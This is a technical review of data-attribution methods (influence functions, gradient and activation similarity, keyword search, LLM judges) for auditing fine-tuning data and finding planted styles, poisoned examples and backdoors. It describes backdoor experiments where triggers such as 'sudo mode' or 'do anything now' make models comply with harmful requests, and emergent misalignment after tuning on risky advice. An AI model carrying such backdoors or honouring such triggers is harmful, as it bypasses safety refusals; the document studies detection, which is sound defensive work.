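Pan and colleagues designed the test for data valuation, not auditing. In their scenario, a buyer wants a model that responds to "Howdy!" with science fiction, so the planted examples are the valuable ones. The buyer can supply queries containing both the trigger and the style. An auditor who already knew both would have little use for a ranking, because a text search for "Howdy!" would find every planted example.

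The shared trigger also makes it hard to tell why the planted examples scored high. Their gradients may resemble the query gradients because of the greeting, the space vocabulary or the absurd advice. Length is a less likely explanation, because the rewriting prompt asked ChatGPT to keep each answer about as long as the original.

One of Pan and colleagues' results suggests that part of the signal comes from simple overlap between texts. They ran ALinFiK on checkpoints from the pretraining of four Pythia models, starting with the randomly initialised networks. Even with those networks, it found about 1,200 planted examples, 2.7 times the number expected by chance. A network with random weights has learned nothing about science fiction, so its gradients can reflect only crude features of the text, such as which words two examples share. After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, ALinFiK found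 about 3,000, close to the final level. A model at that stage can barely write, so the ranking probably doesn't depend on the model having learned much about style.

ALinFiK's encoder could also have learned the keyword, because it reads the text of each example. The study of sample sizes fits this explanation. When trained on 100 scored examples, ten of them labelled valuable, the encoder found 1,026 to 1,783 planted examples. With 500, it found 2,915 to 3,290, nearly as many as with 5,000. An encoder can probably learn to recognize a greeting or a space theme from a few dozen positive examples, but a subtle manner of answering would be harder.

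The encoder also found more planted examples than RapidIn, even though its training scores were computed with RapidIn's method of compressing gradients. If most of the high-scoring examples in the sample shared a word or a theme, the encoder could have learned that feature and recognised it in planted examples with low gradient scores. But it can't have relied on the keyword alone, because that would have ranked all 5,000 planted examples first.

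BM25's count of 575 is surprisingly low, given the shared greeting and how often words like "cosmic" appear in the planted answers. Pan and colleagues name the software package they used and report no significant changes to it. They don't say how they split the text into words, whether they matched instructions or answers, or how they combined the scores from 100 queries. The formula may explain part of the result. In the standard version, a word that occurs in 5,000 of 57,000 texts has a weight of about 2.3, while a word in only ten has a weight of about 8.6. The trigger is not a rare word because there are so many planted examples, so a few rarer words in a query can outweigh it. Even so, a count only 1.3 times chance probably reflects the setup more than the limits of keyword search.

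The large planted share also makes the precision look better than an auditor should expect. On the smallest model, ALinFiK selected 66% of the planted examples and 3.3% of the clean ones. At the same rates, a search for 52 planted examples among 52,000 would return about 34 planted examples and 1,700 clean ones, a precision of 2%. That is still 20 times chance, but the auditor would have to read about 50 of the returned examples to find each planted one.

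### Other tests with the same trigger

The "Howdy!" trigger comes from Lin and colleagues, who used it to test RapidIn on the Alpaca data. Random selection and BM25 did poorly in that test as well. Ranking by embedding similarity did reasonably well, which they attribute to the model's outputs sharing the trigger and similar content with the poisoned examples. An embedding is a vector that represents a text, and comparing embeddings requires no gradients, so the planted examples could be recognised without estimating their effect on the model.

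Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on ALinFiK, later repeated the test with 438 planted examples in a pool of 5,000. Their paper, *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, introduces RISE, a method that uses only the gradient of the model's output layer. That gradient is the product of the model's final activations and its prediction errors, both available without a backward pass.

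For each query, Ran and colleagues computed AUPRC from only the highest- and lowest-scoring examples, so the values are not comparable with an AUPRC for the full ranking. Using the top and bottom five examples on Pythia-1B, RISE scored 0.996, TrackStar 0.653 and RapidIn 0.190. RapidIn's AUC was 0.24, well below the chance level of 0.5, which means it placed planted examples at the bottom of the ranking more often than at the top.

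That result looks inconsistent with the 59% to 65% that RapidIn achieved in Pan and colleagues' test. The timing of the scoring may explain some of the difference. Pan and colleagues scored the data before fine-tuning, as a buyer would. Ran and colleagues scored it both before and after, and report the average of the two results and half the gap between them. For RapidIn on Pythia-1B, those figures are 0.456 and 0.323, so it scored about 0.78 at one stage and 0.13 at the other, but the figures don't show which stage had the higher score. RISE and TrackStar were far more stable, with gaps of less than 0.07. An auditor usually wants to explain a model after fine-tuning, and so needs a method that works at that stage.

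Ran and colleagues also made the planted examples rarer by adding documents from C4, a large collection of web text. With 100,000 added documents, 23.8% of the examples in RISE's top ten were positives, compared with 7.2% for BM25. With a million added, the figures were 5.9% and 3.0%. Positives made up 0.046% of the larger pool, so RISE did about 130 times better than chance, but its top ten still contained fewer than one positive on average.

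This version of the test is limited as a test of style because Ran and colleagues counted every document that contained "howdy!" as a positive, including web pages that happened to use the word. A text search for "howdy!" would therefore have scored 100%. Web pages also look quite different from instruction–response pairs, so the added documents may be easier to reject than ordinary training examples.

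### Conflicting results on sentence transformations

A sentence transformation changes the form of a text according to a fixed rule. It is a cleaner plant than science fiction in one respect, because it mostly keeps the underlying words. Kwon and colleagues used ten such rules in their 2023 test of DataInf. One removes all the vowels, turning "Sunrises herald hopeful tomorrows" into "Snrss hrld hpfl tmrrws". Others reverse the word order, double every consonant or capitalise every other letter.

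Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat with LoRA on 90 examples of each rule. For each test example, they ranked all 900 training examples and measured what share of the top 90 followed the same rule. A random ranking would average 10%. DataInf reached 99.7%, with an AUC of 1.000, and plain gradient dot products reached 98.5%, with an AUC of 0.999.

A cue in the prompts helped produce the near-perfect scores. Kwon and colleagues put a different chatbot name before the prompts for each rule to make the rules easier to learn, so the name in a query identified the right training examples, much as "Howdy!" did. The fine-tuned model also applied the rules correctly only 35% of the time. A ranking can evidently group examples by rule even when the model usually fails to follow the rules, so a good ranking does not prove that the top examples taught the model the behaviour.

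In the same paper, DataInf did less well on visual style. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on cartoons, pixel art and line sketches, again with the style named in each prompt. On average, 69% of the top-ranked training images matched the style of the test image, compared with 33% expected by chance. Plain dot products reached 53%.

*For-Value* (Deng, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the transformation test with a method much like RISE. The method takes each pair of tokens from the query's response and the training response, multiplies the similarity of the model's final activations by the similarity of its prediction errors, and adds up the products. It placed at least 98.9% of the right examples at the top on both models tested. Because it used the original models, before any fine-tuning, the ranking predicts which examples would help the model produce the queried output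 rather than showing what a particular fine-tuning run taught it.

Li and colleagues used the same ten rules on two other models and got very different results. The table gives the share of top-ranked examples that followed the same rule as the query.

| Model | Plain dot product | DataInf | For-Value | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 98.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 56.3% |
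| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.0% | 82.6% | 98.9% | 14.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 12.6% | 24.4% | not tested | 98.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28.2% | 21.1% | not tested | 98.8% |

Deng and colleagues reported the results for the first two models, and Li and colleagues reported those for the last two. Deng and colleagues' figures for the dot product and DataInf on the Llama model match those of Kwon and colleagues exactly, including the standard deviations. Deng and colleagues probably reused the original results. If so, the 2023 success would have no independent replication on that model.

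Several differences in setup could explain the gap. Kwon and colleagues trained for 25 epochs with LoRA matrices of rank 8, while Li and colleagues trained for at most 10 epochs with rank 4. Li and colleagues don't mention the chatbot names when they describe the data, and the task would be harder without them. They also call an example more influential when its score has a larger absolute value. If they ranked examples this way, those that strongly oppose the queried transformation would also have ranked near the top, whereas Kwon and colleagues counted only helpful examples. It is unclear which of these differences mattered, but the method is hard to rely on if its success depends on such choices.

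Embedding similarity also gives inconsistent results. Li and colleagues compared the final-layer activations at the last token and reached 98%. Deng and colleagues tested a version taken from work on image generators, and it reached 15% on the Qwen model. "Embedding similarity" covers a family of methods, and the choice of activations can apparently determine whether the rankings are near-perfect or near-random.

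### The case against influence functions

Li and colleagues also tested backdoors. They trained models to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt ended with a trigger such as "sudo mode" or "do anything now". Given an output that a trigger had produced, they looked for training examples with the same trigger. With one trigger in the dataset, 73% to 79% of the examples that the gradient methods ranked highest were correct. With three triggers the figure was 21% to 35%, and with five it was 18% to 27%. When examples were ranked by the similarity of their final activations instead, 89% to 100% of the highest-ranked were correct, regardless of the number of triggers.

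Part of that decline is expected because the chance level falls as the number of triggers grows. If the examples without a trigger form a category the same size as each of the others, chance is 50% with one trigger, 25% with three and 17% with five. The gradient methods were clearly above chance in the simplest case and close to chance in most of the others.

The backdoor test is also stricter than an auditor needs. The models learned to comply with harmful requests in response to every trigger, and their responses differed mainly in the first words, such as "Good!" or "Sure!". An example with one trigger may therefore make the response to another trigger more likely. Li and colleagues would count a high ranking for that example as an error, even though it would help an auditor find poisoned data.

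A retraining experiment supports Li and colleagues' criticism. They fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method ranked highest. For the sentence transformations and an emotion recognition task, the examples chosen by activation similarity produced better models than those chosen by influence scores. On arithmetic word problems, all the methods produced models about as good as one trained on the full dataset. The influence rankings were also much better on those problems, with 68% to 85% of the top examples coming from the right category. So even Li and colleagues' own results don't show that influence rankings are consistently poor.

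They offer three explanations for the failures. One is that the Hessian correction does very little in practice. They argue that a LoRA-tuned model has curvature in only a few directions, so after damping, the inverse Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the score reduces to a dot product. The results for LiSSA, an older iterative method, support this, since they were usually almost the same as the dot product's. But DataInf sometimes gave quite different results, as on Llama-2-7B-chat.

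The mathematical argument also has a gap, because a Hessian with few curved directions can still have strong curvature in them. When the curvature estimate comes from the training gradients, those gradients lie entirely within the curved directions. Li and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of the average curvature, so the curvature in those directions is on average at least ten times the damping. An exact inverse could therefore still change the ranking, and the failure may come from approximating the inverse.

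Another explanation is that fine-tuning does not end at a clear minimum. Li and colleagues tracked the methods across checkpoints and found that the accuracy of influence scores was poor and varied between checkpoints, while activation similarity remained accurate. This is a problem for an auditor, who usually has one checkpoint and no planted examples to test whether influence scores are accurate there.

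The most fundamental explanation, in their view, is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmful examples and fine-tuning it on harmless ones moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13. But the share of harmful requests that succeeded changed by 91 percentage points with the harmful examples and by 0.24 points with the harmless ones. This shows that distance predicts behaviour poorly, but an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, so two changes of the same length can have very different scores.

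Later results suggest that the choice of query measure also matters. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests gradient similarity on a conditional backdoor, with about a tenth of the training data poisoned. When the query was the loss on the whole response, as in most of the work above, the AUPRC was 0.095, slightly below the 0.105 of a random ranking. When the query was the answer margin, roughly how strongly the model prefers one answer to the alternatives, the AUPRC rose to 0.296 and the AUC to 0.73, and about a third of the top 5% of examples were poisoned. Activation similarity had an average AUPRC of 0.258, but the standard deviation across three training runs was 0.235, making it far less dependable than in Li and colleagues' tests.

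The loss on a whole response includes many tokens that do not carry the planted behaviour. For a planted style, the counterpart of the answer margin would be the model's preference for a styled answer over a plain one with the same content. Subtracting the plain answer would cancel much of what the two share, including the topic and the advice, and leave a query that depends mainly on the style.

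## Does a high score reflect the style or something that accompanies it?

A pirate-voiced answer to "How do I make tomato soup?" resembles both the training examples written in a pirate's voice and the ones that are soup recipes. Training on a plain recipe makes words such as "simmer" and "garlic" more likely, and the pirate answer contains those words. The plain recipe can therefore score high against the pirate query while teaching the model nothing about the pirate voice. The score is accurate, because the recipe does lower the loss on the query, but that loss covers the whole answer and the auditor cares only about the voice.

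Wording, length and layout can mislead in the same way as topic. For example, if a planted style always comes with bullet points, ordinary bulleted answers may take many of the top places. A shared feature can also make a method look better than it is, as "Howdy!" may have done in the tests on science-fiction answers.

### Format and task

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the format of an answer from its task. They rewrote five question-answering benchmarks, ranging from trivia to school mathematics to predicting the output of code, in seven answer formats each. The formats were True/False, Yes/No, four ways of labelling multiple-choice options, and JSON, a structured data format. Any two of the 35 resulting datasets therefore shared a task, a format or neither.

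For 64 examples in each dataset, they computed the gradient on the answer alone. They left out the model's embedding tables, so that shared answer words could not drive the similarity. They then averaged the cosine between gradients over all pairs of examples from two datasets, *A* and *B*. Noise in the individual gradients pulls this average towards zero, so they divided it by a measure of how consistent each dataset is:

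$$\tilde{c}(A,B) = \frac{\hat{c}(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}} .$$

Here $\hat{c}(A,B)$ is the average cosine between the datasets, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines within them.

The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between datasets with different tasks but the same kind of format, and about 0 between datasets with the same task but different kinds of format. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and was already present in early pretraining checkpoints.

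The result is partly good news for an auditor, because a planted style that changes the layout of answers should strongly affect the gradients. However, most of the answers in this experiment were a single word, letter or number. The letter "B" contains almost no information about the question, so it is unsurprising that its gradient doesn't reflect the task. A 200-word recipe has far more tokens through which the topic can affect the gradient.

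Kim and colleagues also looked at longer, more natural data, using LESS's selections for three target benchmarks. For a target with multiple-choice answers, letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For a target with step-by-step reasoning, examples with such reasoning were 2.4 times as common, or 1.7 times under a broader definition of reasoning. For a target with short answers, short answers were 1.9 times as common. Format therefore biased the selections but didn't determine them. For example, letter answers made up only 0.9% of the pool and about 3% of the selection for the multiple-choice target.

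Sometimes the surface feature is what the auditor wants to find. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) examines why a model states high or low confidence in an answer. It retrieves ten training examples related to the question and answer, and ten related to the wording of the confidence statement, then compares their influence on the stated confidence. According to Kim and colleagues, the retrieval picked up surface markers of certainty instead of content. Those markers are a poor basis for confidence, but finding them would help an auditor looking for a planted habit of sounding certain.

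### A controlled test with grammar and facts

Similar gradients do not show that the model learned anything from the matching examples. *Under the Influence* checks whether it did by retraining. It trains one model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that have a particular property. If only the first model handles a query correctly, the removed sentences probably taught it to do so. The paper then ranks training sentences by their influence on those queries and counts how many of the top ten have the property.

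The researchers tested four grammatical phenomena, using pairs of sentences that differ only slightly:

- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- **Negative polarity items:** "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- **Quantifiers after "there":** "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- **Wh-islands:** "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?".

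They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each phenomenon, they ranked a sample of five million sentences by influence contrast, which is a sentence's score for the correct member of a pair minus its score for the incorrect one.

The table shows results for the largest training run. Accuracy is how often a model prefers the correct sentence, with 50% expected from guessing. The last three columns show the share of the top ten examples that had the phenomenon. GradSim is the cosine between gradients with no curvature correction, TrackStar estimates curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC is EK-FAC without its final adjustment.

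| Phenomenon | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC did best on all four, so the curvature correction helped here. But about half of its top ten lacked the phenomenon for negative polarity items and wh-islands, and about 70% lacked it for reflexives. The labels also contain errors. In a hand check, 38% of the sentences flagged by the wh-island filter were false positives, and the filter missed 38% of the real cases.

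BM25, the keyword search, found reflexives perfectly. Subtracting its score for the "herself" sentence from its score for the "himself" sentence cancels the shared words and leaves a search for "himself". BM25 was about as good as K-FAC on wh-islands and worse on the other two phenomena.

The test for facts used relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and counted a training sentence as a hit if it mentioned both. At most 35% of the top ten sentences were hits for a model trained on a general corpus, and at most 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind, and BM25 was worse than both. BM25 improved substantially without the contrast, which had left only the name of the answer in its query.

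These low figures partly reflect how hard it is to isolate a fact. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, and only 52 facts in the general corpus and 261 in Wikipedia clearly depended on them. But the retrieved sentences also show the confound. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and about 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to normalisation, because it gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

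### How far grammar resembles style

Grammar is a better guide to style than facts are because a grammatical pattern, like a style, can appear in a text on any subject. A fact is tied to particular entities, which are also the topic of the sentence, so the fact is hard to separate from the topic.

A pirate's voice should be easier to find than these grammatical patterns, because it affects vocabulary, spelling and tone throughout an answer, while each pattern depends on a word or two in a single sentence. But the GPT-2-type models had to learn the grammar from scratch, whereas an instruction-tuned model's pretraining data usually includes plenty of pirate dialogue. Such a model may need only a few planted examples to start using the voice by default, and the rest would then add little.

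Even the grammar results may reflect particular words more than the underlying pattern. Of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC retrieved, 96% contained the same reflexive as the query, and the corresponding figures were 79% for negative polarity items and 88% for quantifiers. A model may well learn each word's grammar separately, so this doesn't prove that the matches were superficial. But a pirate query full of "matey" could find the planted examples that contain "matey" and miss those that contain "ye scurvy dog". Queries with a varied vocabulary would reduce this risk.

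Another check compared queries that the model had learned from the removed sentences with queries that it had not. A ranking that retrieves examples with the property equally often for both reflects resemblance rather than what the model learned. The share of hits was higher for the learned queries in nearly all settings, which supports the influence scores, but the gap was small for reflexives and wh-islands.

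Some of the apparent misses were also relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it can help teach the model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Influence methods are supposed to find such indirect support, but an auditor would still count a clean example that happens to support the style as a false alarm.

### Subtracting the plain answer

*Under the Influence* found that the contrast was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items, where ranking by the correct sentence alone did much worse. It made little difference for the other two phenomena or for facts. For a training example *z*, a correct sequence $s^+$ and a minimally different incorrect one $s^-$, the contrast is

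$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-) .$$

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) introduced the idea in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* and used it to find planted errors. They swapped place names in the training data of a news summariser, so that some articles about England had summaries about China. Each of the four swaps affected between 0.35% and 1.2% of the examples. After training, they took five faulty summaries for each swap, corrected the place names, and looked for training examples that raised the probability of the faulty version relative to the corrected one.

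Plain TracIn had an average AUPRC of 0.03, worse than BM25's 0.13, while the full contrastive method reached 0.93. On the swap of London for Belfast, the full method scored 0.96, but only 0.18 without the contrast. Ladhak and colleagues raised TracIn's score on that swap from 0.02 to 0.87 by adding the contrast and a classifier trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring examples. These results are strong evidence that the contrast helps when planted examples are rare, although the planted feature was a name rather than a writing style.

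Contrasting a faulty output with its corrected version matters more for text generation than for simple classification. When a classifier has only two labels, making one more likely makes the other less likely. But a training example for a summariser can make both the faulty and the corrected summary more likely. Similarly, a plain recipe can help the model produce soup recipes in any voice.

For a planted style, $s^+$ would be an answer in the style and $s^-$ a plain answer to the same prompt. This is a proposal, since the experiments above tested grammar, facts and place names. As an example, suppose a model has two parameters, where the first mostly affects cooking content and the second mostly affects the pirate voice. The gradient is (4, 2) on a pirate-voiced soup recipe and (4, −1) on a plain version of the same recipe. The table gives the dot products with four training examples.

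| Training example | Gradient | Pirate query | Plain query | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate-voiced recipe | (3, 2) | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Plain recipe | (3, −0.5) | 11 | 12.5 | −1.5 |
| Pirate-voiced tax advice | (0, 2) | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Plain tax advice | (0, −0.5) | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The plain recipe easily outranks the pirate-voiced tax advice when both are scored against the pirate query alone. The contrast subtracts the query gradients, which gives (0, 3) and removes the cooking part, so both pirate examples score 6 and both plain ones score −1.5.

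If the auditor uses cosine similarity, subtracting one query gradient from the other before dividing by length avoids a leftover value in the cooking parameter. The two gradients have different lengths, 4.47 and 4.12, so dividing each by its length first leaves about −0.08 in that parameter.

With real answers, the contrast removes only what the two answers have in common, so if the pirate answer is also longer than the plain one, or lacks its bullet points, those differences still affect the score. Kim and colleagues found that format strongly affects gradients, so the auditor should keep the length and layout of the two answers as similar as possible. Using many prompts on unrelated topics should also help, because the leftover traces of each topic will tend to average out while the style stays the same.

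*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used a looser version of the contrast to trace toxic language to its training data. They found that documents with high influence on toxic queries often contained common, harmless tokens such as punctuation and the word "the". To correct for this, they subtracted the average gradient on non-toxic text from the average gradient on toxic text. This needs no matched pairs, but the score still reflects any other differences between the two sets, such as their usual topics.

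The method also scores each token of a training document separately, which is possible because the document's loss is a sum over tokens. An auditor could use these scores to see whether an example ranked high because of "matey" or "simmer".

A contrast need not involve storing any gradients for the training examples. Ladhak and colleagues made two copies of the model, trained one for a few steps on the faulty outputs and the other on the corrected ones, and compared each training example's loss under the two. For a style, the score would be

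$$L_z(\theta_{\text{plain}}) - L_z(\theta_{\text{styled}}) ,$$

which is high when the example is easier to predict after a little training on styled answers than after the same amount on plain ones. Each training example then needs only a forward pass through each copy.

### Replacing the answer with a direction

The contrast still depends on particular answers. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead measure how strongly a trait shows up inside the model. They represent the trait by a direction *v* in the activations of one layer. The direction can come from a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to detect the trait from activations. If $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for an input *x*, the strength of the trait is

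$$f_v(x;\theta) = v \cdot a_\ell(x;\theta) .$$

The influence of a training example *z*, measured on a query *q*, is then

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(q;\theta)^\top H^{-1} g_z .$$

Kowal and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign. With it, a positive score means training on *z* strengthens the trait, because training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to $g_z$.

To see why this score should depend less on wording, compare the gradients of the two measures for the parameters up to layer $\ell$. Let $J_q$ be the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the activation changes with those parameters when the input is *q*. By the chain rule,

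$$\nabla_\theta L_q = J_q^\top\, \nabla_{a_\ell} L_q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_\theta f_v(q) = J_q^\top\, v .$$

The loss gradient starts from $\nabla_{a_\ell} L_q$, which depends on every word the model has to predict in the query. Concept Influence replaces this with *v*, which is the same for all queries, so the query's words affect the result only through $J_q$.

This reduces the dependence on wording but doesn't remove it. The probe can also reintroduce the confound. If its pirate texts are all about the sea and its plain texts are not, *v* will partly represent the sea. Matched pairs of styled and plain answers would train a better probe, for the same reason that they make better queries. The method also ignores any effect of fine-tuning on the layers after $\ell$, because those layers cannot change the activation.

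Kowal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model trained on a mix of neutral and extreme political opinions. Their query is an answer that recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features that often correspond to recognisable themes. The top themes for ordinary influence functions included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. The top themes for Concept Influence included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, and almost all of the influence came from the extreme examples.

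This is only one query, and themes such as oppression and criminality are still topics, even if closer to the trait. Kowal and colleagues also report that Concept Influence's top theme scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top theme for ordinary influence. That ratio means little, because one score measures a change in activation and the other a change in loss.

### Sensitivity to the query set

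Changing what the query measures can greatly change the ranking. On three of four datasets, the scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, although both methods used the same kind of curvature estimate and the same training examples.

Even small changes to a fixed set of queries can change the scores. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the validation set, which plays the role of the query set in data valuation. They computed Shapley values for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a point by its closest training points. On synthetic data and six real datasets, more noise pushed the values towards zero and left fewer training points with positive values. Shen and colleagues explain that the noise changes which training points are closest to each validation point, so different training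 points get the credit.

These classifiers are far simpler than language models, and the experiments measure the spread and sign of the values more than their order. Shrinking every value by the same factor would not change the ranking, but the explanation implies that credit shifts from some training points to others, which can reorder them. Changes in sign would directly affect an auditor who flags every example with a negative score.

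The pirate example shows how the same problem could arise in an audit. Suppose the model uses the pirate voice only half the time, and the auditor puts all the model's soup recipes into the query set. The average query gradient falls from (4, 2) to (4, 0.5). The score of the pirate-voiced tax advice drops from 4 to 1, while that of the plain recipe rises from 11 to 11.75, so the ranking favours cooking even more. With the contrast, the query becomes (4, 0.5) minus (4, −1), or (0, 1.5), which halves every contrast score but leaves the order unchanged.

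## How do influence rankings compare with other ways of auditing the data?

An auditor who has sample outputs in a planted style can usually describe the style too. The auditor can then have a language model score every training example against that description, or use a probe to look for the style in a model's activations. When the bad examples were obviously bad to a reader, these methods usually found more of them than influence scores did. Gradient methods had their best result on data that looked harmless.

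Most of these comparisons concern harmful or toxic examples, not style. The Howdy!Alpaca experiment came closest to testing for a planted style, but it compared gradient methods only with keyword search and random selection.

### Searching and judging the text

The methods that need the least compute compare texts directly, either by shared words, as BM25 does, or by embeddings. The embeddings can come from a general text encoder or from the audited model's own activations. Word and embedding searches can both match examples by topic instead of style.

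An LLM judge is a language model that scores each training example separately for a described trait. The auditor writes the description and a scale, runs the judge and sorts the examples by score. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee used Gemini 3 Flash with a scale from −5 to 5. When the trait is telling upset users that their feelings are valid, a response that does this prominently scores 5, and one that deals only with the facts scores −5. They instructed the judge to ignore the topic and look for patterns in the response that could teach the habit indirectly. They refined the prompt on 100 examples, using Claude Opus 4.6's scores as the reference.

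A judge scores examples without using the audited model, so it gives the same score to an example that taught the model the style and to an identical one that changed nothing. This matters if the goal is to learn which examples caused the behaviour, but hardly at all if the goal is to find all the planted ones.

### Looking for the trait in the activations

A probe needs examples of the trait to learn from, and a language model can write them. Rosser and Lee asked OLMo-3-32B for responses that would score 5 and −5 on the judge's scale. They recorded the activations on each response and trained a logistic regression to separate the two groups. The regression produces a direction *w*, and the score of a training example *x* is

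$$s(x) = \frac{w \cdot (h(x) - \mu)}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where *h*(*x*) is the average activation on the example and $\mu$ is the average over the training set. Subtracting $\mu$ shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking depends only on how far each example's activation points along *w*.

Activation shift uses the change that fine-tuning made to the model. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the average activations before and after tuning. The auditor takes *K* queries that bring out the behaviour, averages the change on them, and compares it with the change on each training example:

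$$v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[h_1(q_k) - h_0(q_k)\big], \qquad s(x) = \frac{v \cdot \big[h_1(x) - h_0(x)\big]}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

This requires both versions of the model but no written description. The direction *v* also picks up everything else that tuning changed on those queries. If the tuned model's answers are longer as well as more pirate-like, *v* will reflect both changes.

### How projection follows from Concept Influence

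Some activation methods are closely related to influence functions. Concept Influence replaces the query's loss with the strength of a trait along a direction *v*, and scores a training example by $-\nabla_\theta f_v(q)^\top H^{-1} g_z$. Kowal and colleagues simplify this score in four steps.

They begin by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. By the chain rule, the gradient on the training example is $g_z = J_z^\top \nabla_{a_\ell} L_z$, where $J_z$ describes how the activation at layer $\ell$ changes with the parameters. The score becomes

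$$-\,v^\top J_q J_z^\top\, \nabla_{a_\ell} L_z .$$

The matrix $J_q J_z^\top$ describes how a parameter change that moves the activation on the training example also moves the activation on the query. Replacing it with the identity assumes that the movement carries over unchanged:

$$-\,v \cdot \nabla_{a_\ell} L_z .$$

The query has now dropped out. What remains is how strongly training on *z* pushes the activation along *v*.

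The next step replaces the gradient with something that needs no backward pass. Training pulls the model from the answer it would give now, *y′*, towards the answer in the dataset, *y*. So the push should point roughly from the activation on *y′* to the activation on *y*, which gives

$$v \cdot \big[a_\ell(x, y) - a_\ell(x, y')\big] .$$

Chen and colleagues proposed this score, called projection difference, in 2025 in their work on persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to character traits. Without the term for the model's own answer, the score is a plain projection, $v \cdot a_\ell(x, y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter. If *v* comes from a probe, this projection ranks examples in the same order as the probe score above.

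The third step is a plausible approximation, because a loss gradient and a difference between two answers' activations are different quantities. The last step matters most for an audit. Suppose two pirate-voiced training answers each have a projection of 5. The first responds to a prompt that asked for a pirate, so the untuned model's own answer might also have a projection of 5, which makes the difference 0. The second responds to an ordinary tax question, so the model's own answer might have a projection of 1, which makes the difference 4. Plain projection gives both training answers the same score, while projection difference gives a higher score to the one whose prompt didn't ask for a pirate. The auditor has to generate the comparison answers with the model as it was before tuning, since the tuned model may already talk like a pirate.

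Each simplification saves time. On 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues measured 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions, 1,170 for Concept Influence, 142 for projection difference and 57 for plain projection. The first two figures exclude the time spent estimating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

### Gradients of the activations

Representation gradient tracing (RepT) still uses a gradient but takes it with respect to the activations instead of the parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, a year after the same group's critique of influence functions.

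RepT picks one layer, usually the one whose activations differ most from those of the layer before. At that layer, it records each training example's activation at the last token of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response. The activation summarises the prompt, and the gradient shows how the model's state would have to change to begin that response. RepT joins the two into one vector and ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the vector computed the same way for a query output.

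Planted answers that all open with "Arr" should have similar gradients at the first token. A style that appears only later, such as a joke at the end of each answer, might barely register. Li and colleagues found that averaging over all tokens worked less well on harmful examples, but did not test a style that appears late.

### Risky advice and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. A model tuned on risky financial advice may start to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to money. Rosser and Lee used this effect to check their tools before turning to ordinary assistant habits. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, ranked all 12,000 with each method, removed the top 6,000 and retrained. To measure misalignment, they sampled 100 answers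 to each of eight questions and had GPT-4o judge them.

| Method | Bad examples caught | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | none | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0.00% |
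| True labels | 100% | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge identified the bad examples almost perfectly, and the probe came second, well behind it. EK-FAC found 20 percentage points more of the bad examples than random removal did, but the models retrained after each kind of removal differed by less than two points. With about 800 answers per model, that difference could be due to chance.

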